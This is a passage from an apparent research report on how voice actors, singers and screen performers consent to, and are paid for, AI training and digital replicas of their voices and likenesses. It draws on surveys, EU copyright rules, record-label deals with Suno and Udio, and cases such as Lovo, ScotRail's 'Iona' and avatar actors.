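The refusers are now relying on regulators and the courts. The VDS has asked the German competition authority to examine whether Netflix is abusing its market position and is supporting a complaint by several voice actors to Berlin's data protection authority, according to mobiFlip's *Netflix unter Druck* (2026).

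Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, also plans to sue Netflix by the end of the year, according to *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026). Medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026) reports his side's claim that information he obtained from Netflix shows it had already trained AI on his recordings without asking or paying him. Netflix says its use of AI is lawful. If Klemm is right, refusing new contracts came too late to protect the recordings Netflix already had.

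### Why some refusals worked better

A handful of disputes can't show how much any single advantage mattered. Most were also about pay, and a union that won on AI may have given up something on wages. Earlier outcomes also influenced later ones, because the game companies and Pact both negotiated after the Hollywood studios had settled. California passed a law on replica contracts two months into the video game strike, which could have pushed the companies in the same direction as the strike. And most accounts of the employers' opening positions come from people with a stake in how the deal looks.

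| Dispute | Union coverage | Replacing the performers | Employer's deadline | Result on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US film and television, 2023 | High at the major studios | Hard, especially in half-finished films | Pressing | Consent and minimum pay for replicas |
| US video games, 2024–25 | Partial | Possible, often abroad | Looser, as games take years to make | Companies dropped the unlimited buy-out |
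| HoYoverse | No union contract | The company did it | Pressing, with frequent updates | Recasting |
| Equity and Pact | Union sets minimum terms | Not tested | No stoppage | Offer of consent project by project |
| German dubbing for Netflix | Two rival organisations | Netflix did it | Release dates, but dubbing is optional | Training clause unchanged |

The most informative comparison is between HoYoverse and the game companies that SAG-AFTRA struck. Performers for both did the same kind of work and made the same demands on AI in the same months. The struck companies wanted a new contract with a union that most of their American voice actors belonged to, and they eventually made concessions to get one. HoYoverse had no such contract to renew. The comparison is imperfect because HoYoverse's actors were also asking for union recognition, a bigger demand than better terms.

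The German case also shows that a large boycott can fail to change the contract. Even if the VDS is right that two-thirds of voice actors refuse, Netflix only has to find replacements among the other third, and the largest union in the field is telling them to accept the work.

Voice work is also easier to recast than screen acting. A studio that loses its lead halfway through a film may have to reshoot her scenes. When Netflix changes Omar Sy's German voice actor in *Lupin*, viewers may complain, but Sy is still on screen.

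A deadline helps performers only if the employer can't meet it without them. *Genshin Impact* gets new story chapters every few weeks, so HoYoverse couldn't wait as long as most game companies, and it hired other actors. Netflix can release the series even if the German soundtrack misses its deadline.

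## What surveys and contract studies show performers sign

The German voice actors who turned down Netflix's contracts knew what they were refusing, and their association had lawyers to examine the terms. Most performers get much less help. Because their contracts are usually private, researchers have mostly had to ask performers what they sign, how well they understand it and whether they ever manage to change it.

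### Pay and negotiation in Britain

The most detailed answers come from British screen performers. Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues surveyed members of the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) for *UK Audiovisual Performers (2024)*. BECS collects payments that performers couldn't practically collect themselves, such as those some countries require for private copying. It paid for the research but did not control the analysis. The survey invitation reached 20,672 people in February 2024, and 2,469 of them (12%) answered at least some questions. Most headline figures cover the 1,548 who spend at least half their working time performing.

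The median performer in this main group made £17,500 from performing in the 2022–23 tax year. Income from other jobs raised the median to £22,500, still less than the £23,795 that somebody on the minimum wage would earn working 40 hours a week. The mean income from performing was much higher, at £42,574, because a few people earned a great deal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everybody has the same income, to 1, if one person has all of it. It was 0.68 for these performers, compared with 0.37 for the UK as a whole.

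An actor who earns this little has a poor outside option, so a small fee may be enough to buy her consent. But she may not live on her earnings alone. The median household income in the group was £45,000, and more than half of the performers grew up in professional or managerial families. Some can probably afford to turn down a bad contract even in a year when they earn little.

Over the previous five years, 56% of the performers had tried to change the terms of a contract, either themselves or through an agent, and 89% of those had succeeded. In the same research centre's survey of British authors, only 24% had tried, and 28% of those had succeeded. Agents may explain some of the difference, since 86% of the performers had had one. Even so, 71% of the performers said they had taken no legal or professional advice before signing a contract, so many evidently don't think of an agent's routine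 work as advice.

The 89% includes anyone who changed any term, even an actor who once got a better fee but failed ten times to remove an AI clause. Four in five of those who negotiated had tried to raise the initial fee. Only 24% had tried to change the rights they were giving the producer, and only 14% (96 people) had tried to change a clause about AI. The results don't show how many of those 96 got what they wanted.

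Of the performers who negotiated anything, more than 10% negotiated AI clauses. Ehlinger and colleagues misread this as the share of contracts in which performers already negotiate such clauses. Of everyone who answered the question about negotiating, less than 8% negotiated AI clauses. That is still well above the roughly 1% who tried to negotiate their pay in the noncompete experiment, although the performers had five years in which to negotiate and usually had an agent to do it for them.

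Although performers ask more often, only about 27% thought their negotiating position had improved over five years, while 36% thought it had got worse and 35% saw no change.

Equity's agreements still cover most of this group's screen work. About 60% said that fewer than one in ten of their film and scripted television contracts fell outside them. Buy-outs seem to be normal for some performers' non-Equity work and rare for others'. 25% of performers said at least nine in ten of their non-Equity contracts were buy-outs, while 42% said fewer than one in ten were. Some of the 42% may have had no non-Equity contracts to count.

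Of the respondents who gave an opinion, 96% thought buy-outs were becoming more common. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, because performers talk to each other and one notorious contract can convince hundreds of them that buy-outs are spreading. Fewer respondents, about 360, answered a question about the rights producers want in return for the initial fee, and 64% of them said producers now want more.

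### How producers ask for replicas

Nearly a fifth of the main group, 236 people, said producers had asked them for images or audio suitable for making a digital replica. The researchers then asked whether the producer had wanted signed consent and how broad that consent was.

| What the producer wanted the performer to sign | Performers | Share of the 236 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No consent form | 77 | 33% |
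| Consent limited to that production | 91 | 39% |
| More general consent | 51 | 22% |
| No clear answer | 17 | 7% |

More than half of these performers had received either no consent form or one that covered uses beyond the production. SAG-AFTRA's film agreement, which took effect in the United States at about the same time, would generally have forbidden both.

The true position could be better or worse than this. Some producers may have wanted the material for a fairly harmless purpose, such as replacing the performer in a dangerous stunt, and the question also covers requests that the performer turned down. But some of the 77 may have consented in the main contract without noticing. In the whole group, 60% were not confident that they understood the fees and rights in their own contracts.

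It is also unclear how many performers resisted. If all 96 who tried to negotiate AI clauses were among the 236 whom producers approached, about 40% of that group resisted. But some of the 96 may have been trying to add a ban on AI to a contract that didn't mention it.

Another 8% of the main group, 98 people, said somebody had used a digital lookalike or soundalike of them without their consent, and 37 said a professional producer had done it. Performers can report only the copies they know about, and some may be mistaken about what they saw or heard.

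People with a bad experience of AI may also have been more likely to reply. The 287 people in the full sample who had received a request for replica material were 16% of those who answered the question, but only 1.4% of everyone who got the email. The researchers found that the sample matched BECS's payment records well, which is reassuring about whether it is representative on income, but not on experience of AI. However, the email invited people to a survey about earnings and contracts, which should attract fewer people with a grievance about AI than a survey devoted to AI.

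Age is probably a bigger problem. Only about 5% of the main group were under 35, compared with roughly a third of the UK labour force, and young actors are likely to have the least power to refuse a scan. The results also do not separate background actors from other actors.

Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022) draws on a survey devoted to AI, which ran for five weeks from the end of November 2021 and received 430 responses. Only 18% of respondents, about 77 people, had done AI work. Of those, 79%, or about 61 people, felt they had not fully understood their rights before they signed. The most common kind of AI work was performance capture, which does not necessarily involve a replica of the actor.

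Equity published these results while campaigning for stronger performers' rights, and a "full understanding" is a high standard for any contract. The figure is still plausible. In the much larger survey two years later, 55% of the main group lacked confidence in their knowledge of performers' rights in general, so contracts for AI work may be only somewhat more confusing than other contracts.

The comments people sent to Equity are more useful than its percentages. One actor on a big production, who had already signed a non-disclosure agreement, agreed to a body scan for visual effects and learned only later that the production could reuse the scan in related media. Another was offered work as the synthetic voice of a large technology company, which would not reveal its name until the actor had signed away all rights. "Because of secrecy, there was no one to negotiate," the actor wrote. A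 third had seen audiobook jobs described as in-house research, with contracts that let the company own the voice forever. Lehrman says Lovo told him something similar about research.

Voice artists were already the most worried, with 93% of audio artists in Equity's survey seeing AI as a threat to jobs in the performing arts, against 65% of all respondents. Academic work on them is scarce. Ehlinger and colleagues say that scholars have generally neglected performers outside music, and mention the law scholar Mathilde Pavis as an exception. She and two colleagues studied the British voice-over industry in 2019, and Equity took its proposals for reforming performers' rights largely from her.

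### Secret and unwritten contracts

Non-disclosure agreements also hinder researchers. *Study on contractual practices affecting the transfer of copyright and related rights* (Nunu, Mosoreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people would not discuss particular clauses because they had signed such agreements. Although the research team was working for the European Commission, it had to rely on interviews, a survey and earlier research for most of what it learned about performers' contracts.

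None of these surveys collected the contracts. To learn what AI clauses usually contain, researchers would have to gather a large sample of contracts and record for each one whether the consent is separate, which later uses it covers and what the performer gets for it. The clauses that become public tend to come from union warnings, like the one about the Galaxy casting call, and unions naturally publicise the worst ones.

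Some performers have no written contract. *Streams & Dreams Part 2* (Johansson and Yule, 2024) reports on a survey of 9,542 musicians in 19 EU countries, which performers' organisations ran between January and March 2024. Among session musicians, who play on other people's recordings for a fee, 64% usually work on a verbal agreement and 43.5% have never signed a written one. A verbal agreement to play for an afternoon is unlikely to mention replicas. If the producer later makes one, the two sides may have only their memories as evidence of what the musician agreed to.

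Since 2013, session musicians have had a right in the EU to extra yearly payments for recordings between 50 and 70 years old. Some never receive the money because paperwork is missing and nobody can establish who played. Payments for training a model on old recordings, or for imitating a particular guitarist, could easily have the same problem.

### Bargaining power and collective agreements

Film and television performers told Nunu and colleagues that their bargaining power had grown, which they attributed to the growing number of union collective agreements. Screenwriters and other authors in the same industry reported weak bargaining power. They often sold all their rights for a lump sum or received royalties they considered low.

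The evidence is too weak to make this contrast strong support for collective agreements. The 747 responses to the Commission's survey came from five creative sectors and included novelists, songwriters and visual artists as well as performers. Only three of the team's 25 in-depth interviews about authors and performers were with individuals. The rest were with organisations, including 13 collecting societies and five unions, and unions have an interest in saying that union agreements work.

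British performers were more likely to say that their position had worsened than that it had improved. The two results may be compatible, because Equity's agreements already covered most of the British performers' screen work, and they perhaps had less to gain than performers in countries where such agreements were new.

The Commission's study provides little evidence about performers in music or games. Only 39 music performers took part, and just eight of them had transferred rights and answered the whole questionnaire. All ten respondents from the games industry were authors rather than performers.

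In film and television, 51% of respondents said their pay was rarely fair and 33% said it was never fair. One of the main reasons was that they had to agree a price before production, when nobody knew what the work would earn. An actor who consents to a replica on the day she is hired has the same problem, and she also may not know how much the producer will use the replica.

### The EU's fair-pay rights

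Chapter 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive tries to correct pay that turns out to be unfair. It gives authors and performers rights over their pay for ordinary recorded work, but has no specific provisions on replicas. They mostly have to use those rights against companies that decide whether to hire them again, so the chapter is the closest thing to a large trial of what happens when performers have to enforce their own rights.

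Under Article 18, performers who license or transfer their rights should, as a general principle, receive "appropriate and proportionate remuneration". According to the directive's introduction, a lump sum can meet this standard but "should not be the rule". National governments choose how to implement the principle, and most simply copied the wording into their own law. The directive also sets out four more specific rights.

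- **Article 19** requires companies to report at least once a year on how they have used a performance, what revenue it has brought in and what they owe. A country can exempt them where the performer's contribution is not significant, unless she shows that she needs the information to claim more money.
- **Article 20** lets a performer claim more money if her original pay turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what the work has earned. It does not apply where a collective agreement already provides something comparable.
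- **Article 21** offers an alternative to going to court, such as mediation, but it is voluntary.
- **Article 22** lets a performer take back rights that she transferred exclusively to a company that isn't using them. Greece, Portugal and Sweden have excluded film and television from this right.

Suppose an actor gets €5,000 for a series that becomes an international hit. Under Article 19, she should be able to find out what it has earned, and under Article 20 she can ask for a larger share. If the producer refuses, she can propose mediation, but the producer can refuse that too, and she would then have to go to court.

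Governments had until June 2021 to bring these rights into national law, and most were late. In November 2025, collecting societies sent a questionnaire to actors in 11 EU countries for *Acting Fairly* (2026), a report by AEPO-ARTIS, the European association of performers' collecting societies. Of the 2,382 actors who replied, nearly half were in Portugal and Hungary. AEPO-ARTIS had also helped to run the musicians' survey, in which 4,215 respondents had a royalty contract with a record label.

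| Right | Who has to act first | Actors | Musicians signed to a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly report (Article 19) | The company | 12% of those on royalties had received one | 35% had received one in the past year |
| More pay (Article 20) | The performer | 6% of those on royalties and 8% of those on lump sums had asked | 4% had asked since June 2021 |
| Mediation or similar (Article 21) | Either side, if both agree | 11% of those on royalties and 3% of those on lump sums had used it in a dispute | 15% of those in a dispute had used it |
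| Taking back unused rights (Article 22) | The performer | A handful had tried | 6% had tried |

Neither survey has a response rate, because the organisations don't report how many people received the questionnaire. Johansson and Yule give a completion rate of 71%, which is not the same as a response rate, and a margin of error of 1%. That margin assumes a random sample, but these musicians chose to take part.

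Only 19% of the actors had ever worked under a contract that paid them royalties directly. Lump sums therefore remain the rule, whatever the directive intended, and 93% of actors thought them an unfair way to share streaming revenue. (In some countries actors also receive money through collecting societies, which the 19% leaves out.)

It is harder to say how far the directive itself has failed. Neither survey has earlier figures on the use of these rights, and the question about royalties covered an actor's whole career, much of which may have come before the law. A performer may also not use Article 20 because she has no claim. The cast of an unsuccessful series isn't owed more money, and as Johansson and Yule point out, a musician's low royalties may just reflect low sales. Judging whether 6% is low would require knowing how many performers had been in a hit on bad terms.

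The reporting duty is a better test, because companies generally owe the report whether or not the work succeeded, and the performer doesn't have to ask for it. Two-thirds of signed musicians and seven-eighths of actors on royalties say they never got one. Some may have overlooked a statement, and one musician admitted never logging in to read the label's figures, but it is unlikely that so many performers missed theirs.

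The share of signed musicians who had received detailed reports ranged from 20% in Croatia to 76% in Greece. Some national samples were small, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Musicians' comments suggest that bigger labels have better reporting systems, and some small labels may not know they have a duty to report.

### Why performers rarely use these rights

Many musicians first learned about the rights from the survey. Others already knew about them but couldn't afford to act. One believed a producer was streaming old tracks without a valid licence but gave up on suing because a lawyer would cost tens of thousands of euros.

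Without these reports, performers also find it harder to use their other rights. One musician asked how anyone could request a higher royalty without knowing what the label earned from the recordings. Actors paid a lump sum can demand the figures to prepare a claim, but only 8% had ever done so. Also 8% had asked for more money, though they may not be the same actors.

Few performers have gained anything, but some of those who asked have. About 150 signed musicians had asked their labels for higher royalties or an extra payment. Roughly a third of them got better terms, and 35 had received more money by the time of the survey. Among the actors who had asked for more, 37% got an extra payment. If everybody answered the question, that would be about 67 of 180 actors.

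A success rate of 37% seems to conflict with AEPO-ARTIS's conclusion that Articles 19 to 22 "can never be of value to actors". But all the successes were in Germany, Slovenia and Slovakia. Germany has let authors demand fairer pay since 2002, so its producers may have been used to such claims long before the directive. Actors may also have asked only when they had an unusually good case.

### Reports of retaliation

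Blacklisting was the most common complaint among the 350 or so actors who added comments to the AEPO-ARTIS survey, although they hadn't been asked about it. An actor in Germany said that Disney had "reassigned" them twice as a punishment for seeking more money. One in Slovakia said they were removed from a shoot as soon as they asked for a share of licence income. A Hungarian actor said that actors had to accept a buy-out before the casting, and that anyone who wanted to negotiate wasn't invited. Another German actor wrote that "there are lists", especially in voice-over work.

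These accounts give only the actors' side, and a producer can have many reasons for not hiring somebody again. They are good evidence that some actors believe they have suffered for asking, but they can't show how common this is. AEPO-ARTIS calls the fear of blacklisting "almost universal", but about 85% of the actors left no comment, and people with a complaint are more likely to comment.

Musicians seem less afraid, by their own account. In their survey, 63% of those signed to a label said they would feel comfortable using mediation or something like it, though only 15% of those who had been in a dispute had tried it. Labels could also refuse to take part. Some musicians did worry about seeming "troublesome", and one said a company had warned that bringing in a lawyer would show a lack of trust and end the artist's chances. But a session musician reported that the fees had started on the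 day the musician dared to insist on them.

Both successful claims and the two most specific accounts of punishment came from Germany and Slovakia, possibly because more actors ask there. In a country where no actors ask, they have no successes or punishments to report, and their silence could come from fear, ignorance or contentment.

An actor's belief that she could lose future jobs may affect her pay more than whether she actually would, because the fear alone lowered her fee in the bargaining model. Tsimitakis (2026), in *European Actors Cheated Out of Streaming Millions, Study Finds*, quotes Ioan Kaes, then general secretary of AEPO-ARTIS, who called a right that an individual actor has to enforce against a producer "worthless when the consequence may be the loss of future work".

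Kaes wanted a payment for streaming that actors could not sign away and would receive automatically through their collecting societies, which would spare them the confrontation. It would also give AEPO-ARTIS's members more money to administer, which is a reason to be careful with the survey's stronger claims. The Commission is reviewing the directive this year, and AEPO-ARTIS (2026) responded in June.

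When a producer asks for consent to a replica, the actor is answering a request, and more than half of the British performers had bargained over some contract before signing it. Enforcing the limits of that consent is more like making a claim under Article 20, because the actor has to discover that the producer has gone further than she agreed and then accuse a company that she hopes will hire her again. A reporting duty like the one in SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement would help only if companies complied with it better than they seem to comply with Article 19. Her union may be able to bring the complaint for her, but the producer will probably still work out whose replica it is about.

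## Record labels, voice companies and contracts outside union cover

Many performers deal with AI companies without a union agreement. Singers have often signed their recordings over to a label, and voice actors take jobs through websites from clients they never meet. Consent can fail in several ways. A company may never ask for it, or may describe the use so vaguely that the performer can't tell what she is agreeing to. An intermediary that holds her rights may agree without her. Or she may understand the terms and still accept a low price because she needs the money, a problem that a better consent form would not solve.

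Most known cases are disputes that reached the press or a court, so they are not a representative sample. Contented performers rarely make news, although The Logic (2024), a Canadian business site, found John Q. Kubin, a voice actor who hoped that a paid clone would bring him "the most majestic exit from voiceover". Performers who never find out about their replicas are also missing. Lehrman learned of his clone from a podcast, another voice artist learned of hers from a link a friend sent, and one actor's partner's mother happened to see videos that used his avatar.

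### What a recording contract gives the label

A recording contract typically gives the label either ownership of the recordings or an exclusive licence that lasts for years. The artist gets an advance, which the label recovers from her royalties before it pays her anything more. She usually also promises not to record for anyone else during the contract. Rights in the songs are separate and often belong to a music publisher.

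An AI company that wants a training licence for a track negotiates with the label and the publisher. The singer usually has no veto, because she has already transferred the right the AI company is buying.

Owning a singer's recordings doesn't by itself entitle a label to imitate her voice, at least where she has a right of publicity, but her promise of exclusivity may stop her from selling a voice model to anyone else. Each side can then block the other, unless the contract already contains her consent. This favors a star, because the label can't substitute another singer's voice. A newcomer probably can't hold out in the same way, because the label can make her consent a condition of signing her, much as a studio can insist on a scan.

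### Who agreed to the Udio and Suno deals

Udio and Suno sell software that generates songs on request. In 2024 the three biggest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for training on recordings without permission. If the allegations are right, neither the labels nor the artists had consented. Suno has since admitted in a court filing that it took training audio from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

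Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* describes a compensation payment and licences to use recordings and songs on a new subscription service. Warner settled with both Udio and Suno that year. According to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Warner's deal required Suno to retire its existing models, which it did on September 9, 2026, when it launched their replacement, v6. Suno trained v6 partly on material from Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. It says it used nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing it.

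The companies seem to have made the decision about training. Warner picked the recordings, and the partners keep control over which tracks Suno uses, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026). Individual artists can opt in to later products. Announcing the settlement, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, promised artists and songwriters an opt-in for their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. That list does not include training on their recordings.

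The Warner deal seems to rely on an intermediary's consent for training and on each artist's consent for imitation. There is some doubt about training, because KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* refers to the music of "participating artists", which might mean that some artists chose to take part. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) notes that the parties haven't disclosed which artists consented.

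Artists at Universal are in a similar but perhaps slightly better position. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in a memo that the company would seek specific consent from any artist whose voice an AI system imitates. Complete Music Update, a trade newsletter, still thought the big question was whether labels could opt all their artists into the other parts of such a deal without asking them. Udio's new service will reportedly need artists' permission before it offers their recordings to subscribers, and artists can decide whether subscribers may mimic their voices. Udio will train its model on "licensed and authorized" music, a phrase quoted in Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. The phrase does not specify whether artists or only their labels give the authorisation.

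| | Universal and Udio | Warner and Suno |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who agrees to training | Universal, with some reported say for artists | Warner, which chose the recordings |
| Who agrees to voice imitation | The artist, as Universal has promised | The artist |
| What artists earn | Payments for training and for use, at rates not made public | A share of Suno's revenue, which Warner divides |

An artist can't enforce a policy stated in a memo to staff unless her contract says the same. Independent artists who use a distributor such as Believe usually keep their copyrights, so Believe can license their music only if the terms they accepted allow it or they give separate permission.

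### What artists earn from the deals

Warner Music CEO Robert Kyncl told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to*, 2026). The labels decide how to divide their part of that revenue, and the rates don't seem to be public.

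The method of division could matter as much as the rate. Suppose a label sets aside $100,000 for two artists who each supplied ten hours of training audio, and one of them accounts for 95% of their combined streams. The lesser-known artist gets $5,000 if the label divides the money by streams and $50,000 if it divides by hours of audio. Suppose she still owes $20,000 of her advance. If the label counts AI income towards that debt, she receives no cash under the first method and $30,000 under the second. Neither method is obviously correct, because it is hard to tell how much any one recording contributed to a generated song.

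The Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group that the manager Irving Azoff helped found, asked for more information about the Universal deal. The entertainment lawyer Jordan Bromley was "cautiously optimistic but insistent on details", and said that a true partnership needs "appropriate oversight and remuneration" for everyone involved (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*). The missing details include how long the Udio licence lasts and how much Udio pays. Universal's announcement also doesn't make clear how much of the compensation for past training reaches the artists whose recordings Udio allegedly used.

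### The labels' argument

The labels argue that they negotiate better terms than artists could get alone, and they are very likely right about the total sum. A music model learns from an enormous number of recordings, so Suno loses almost nothing if one singer withholds hers. Even a star has little leverage over training, though she has plenty over imitation. A label can withhold a large part of the world's popular music, which is much harder to do without. The label can also sue as the owner of the recordings, while a singer who has assigned hers often can't.

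Kyncl called the Suno deal "deftly negotiated" and described licensing as Warner's "most effective lever" for protecting its artists. Axios similarly wrote that the settlements proved the labels' power over AI companies, especially when the labels act together. A singer acting alone probably could not have persuaded Suno to retire its models.

But a larger total doesn't guarantee the artist a good share of it. The label pays her share, often under a contract she signed before anybody was selling AI music. The label also gains from Suno's subscriptions even when generated songs draw listeners away from her. The Udio deal limits this problem by keeping generated songs on Udio's platform, which is partly why Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, called it "a huge win for Universal" and for the industry. Suno instead caps how many songs its subscribers can download each month.

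A lone artist is also a weak comparison, because artists can act together in other ways. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich in July 2026. Similar societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued. A performers' organisation could in principle negotiate training licences for its members, if they hadn't already assigned the rights.

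Artists keep some rights no matter what their labels agree to. On September 1, 2026, four artists, including the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, sued Suno and asked to represent others in the same position. According to Music Business Worldwide, they allege that Suno used their names and likenesses for profit without asking them. If that is true, a label's licence for the recordings wouldn't necessarily permit that use.

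### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

The two voice actors who sued Lovo took more care than most people would over a small freelance job. One of them, Lehrman, asked his anonymous client to guarantee that it would use the scripts only for one research project. "The scripts will not be used for anything else," the client replied. He also got the client to confirm that it wouldn't rearrange the words. According to the complaint, Lovo then cloned his voice as "Kyle Snow", which became the software's default voice.

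On these facts, the actors agreed to a narrow, clear use of their voices and did not consent to the cloning at all. Lovo maintained that its use was "fully permissioned". It also said that the clones had sold very little and that it had removed them, but the actors allege that both clones remained available.

They brought 16 claims, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken let the contract and publicity claims go ahead, in an opinion that is also useful to other freelancers. New York law requires some long-lasting agreements to be in writing, and Lovo argued that messages on Fiverr didn't qualify. The judge refused to dismiss the contract claim on that ground, even though Lovo's representatives had used screen names.

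A consumer protection claim survived too. Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights in anything they generated. But a subscriber who used one of these clones commercially might also be liable to the actor, so Lovo was selling rights it couldn't give. The actors could sue over this as competitors who had lost customers to a misleading offer. If other courts follow the ruling, buyers of synthetic voices will have a reason to ask where the voices came from.

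The trademark claims failed because trademark law protects signs that tell the public where goods or services come from, and the actors hadn't shown that the public associated their voices with a particular source. A celebrity might have a stronger claim. The fraud claim failed partly because New York compensates victims of fraud for what they lost, not for what they might have earned, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. The claims for unjust enrichment and conversion failed because the publicity statute displaces them.

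The judge let the actors revise their claim about training. They filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo again asked him to dismiss that claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. He never ruled on the request. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the judge paused the case on May 28, 2026.

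Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. If those estimates are right, about $227,000 would remain, before bankruptcy costs, for Lehrman, Sage and any other voice actors in their proposed class, so the actors may collect little even if their case is strong. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

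### An old recording with a new buyer

In 2021 the Scottish voiceover artist Gayanne Potter recorded scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that makes text-to-speech software. She told the BBC in *'Stop using my voice'* that she understood the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning. Two years after the recordings, a friend sent her a link to "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice on ReadSpeaker's website that she is certain is hers. In 2025 the train operator ScotRail began using Iona for announcements.

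ReadSpeaker said it had a "very clear contract" that allowed it to use synthesised voices "for businesses and organisations". Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* also reports that Sky News saw correspondence in which the company appeared to assure her agents that it "would never sell them (the recordings) to anybody else". Both statements could be literally true, because a company can sell the use of a voice model to a railway without handing over the recordings. If that happened, the assurance covered the recordings but not the replica that threatened her work.

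Potter argues that she couldn't have consented to AI that didn't exist in its current form in 2021, according to LBC. This slightly overstates her case, since ReadSpeaker's business was making computers read text aloud, and she may well have expected some sort of artificial voice. But agreeing to help blind people use a website is quite different from agreeing to compete with a synthetic version of yourself for announcing jobs. Unless the contract explained that difference to her, her consent was too vague to mean much.

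Her legal team, led by Mathilde Pavis, complained to the UK data protection regulator in February 2025. The regulator said the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker was in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in Britain. ScotRail bought the use of Iona after that decision.

Publicity was more effective. ScotRail at first said that it had no plans to remove Iona, but by August it had decided to replace the voice (Villegas, 2025, *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer*). Potter had offered to record the announcements herself, but in December ScotRail replaced Iona with another AI voice, made from the voice of an employee, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). Potter had the advantage that thousands of passengers could hear the disputed voice. A clone used in a company's internal training videos would be unlikely to attract as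 much publicity.

Greg Marston, a British voice actor, had a similar shock over a session he recorded for IBM in 2003. IT World Canada's *AI voice cloning threatens livelihoods of voice actors, others* reports that a clone of his voice, called "Connor", later appeared on the Wimbledon website. Neither side probably had cloning in mind at the time of the recording.

Companies can try to avoid such disputes by asking for everything. In *Clone Wars*, a presentation on digital replicas in advertising, the lawyer Murphy (2026) gives a sample clause that grants unlimited use of a performer's voice and persona "in perpetuity throughout the universe". He explains that clients often don't know what they want, so their lawyers hedge and "ask for the moon". This is sensible for a buyer if the extra rights cost nothing. The performer's signature then covers every possible use without telling her about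 any of them. (The NO FAKES bill would limit some licences of this kind.)

### Standard terms for audiobooks

Someone the performer has worked for can also give consent. In February 2023, authors who used Findaway Voices, an audiobook production and distribution service, noticed that its standard agreement let Apple use their audiobooks for machine learning. Apple didn't pay for this, and the permission applied unless the author opted out (Hershberger, *Findaway Voices to Stop Licensing Audiobooks for AI Learning*, 2023). The clause had been there for years, apparently without objection, according to Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change* (2024).

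The agreement was with authors and other rights holders. A narrator hired by an author might never have seen it, even though a speech model would be trained on her voice. The author had in effect consented for her, probably without noticing. To prevent this, the author would have had to read the terms, recognise the problem and opt out on her behalf.

Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023) recounts that many rights holders complained and that SAG-AFTRA met Findaway and Apple within days. Findaway agreed to halt the licensing. When it issued new terms of use a year later, another outcry forced it to change those too. These protests worked much faster than the voice actors' strikes, perhaps because Findaway depended on authors who could take their books to a rival such as Amazon's ACX. It isn't clear whether Apple had already used the files for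 training.

Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, offers narrators better terms. It has invited some American narrators to make replicas of their voices, and says it will use a replica only if the narrator approves the title. The narrator receives a share of the royalties, according to TechSpot. Approving each title settles most questions about who consents and to what, but being paid in royalties leaves the narrator with the commercial risk. If a book sells ten copies, she earns almost nothing from it, although the replica saves her days in a recording booth.

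### Actors who sold their avatars

Some performers agree in writing to a replica, get paid for it and still regret it. Marketing and software companies hire actors, film them in front of a green screen for about half a day, and then sell videos in which the actor's avatar reads any script the customer chooses. *They sold their likeness to AI -- and regretted it* (Mahieddine, 2025) describes three such deals.

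Adam Coy, a New York actor and director, sold the company MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000 in October 2024. A few months later his avatar was claiming to come from the future and predicting disasters. The contract prohibited only pornography and any connection with alcohol or tobacco, so MCM hadn't broken it.

Coy's case comes closest to informed consent at a low price. He knew that he was selling his likeness and for how long, and he thought it was "decent money for little work". His consent wasn't fully informed, because he had expected a cartoon-like avatar. The $1,000 fee was generous for half a day's work, but it came to less than $3 for each day his likeness could be used, and the contract let MCM's customers make his avatar say almost anything.

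Synthesia, a large British avatar company, paid Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, €4,600 to use his likeness for three years, or about €4 a day. He was sleeping on a friend's sofa at the time. "I don't have rich parents and needed the money," he said. Someone later used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia said that its moderators had missed a few videos, partly because of a gap in its enforcement, and that it has since introduced new procedures.

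Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar presented as a surgeon and a gynaecologist in TikTok and Instagram videos selling dubious health cures. His contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. He said he wouldn't have minded "a nice advertisement", which suggests he had agreed to a wide range of uses without picturing the bad ones.

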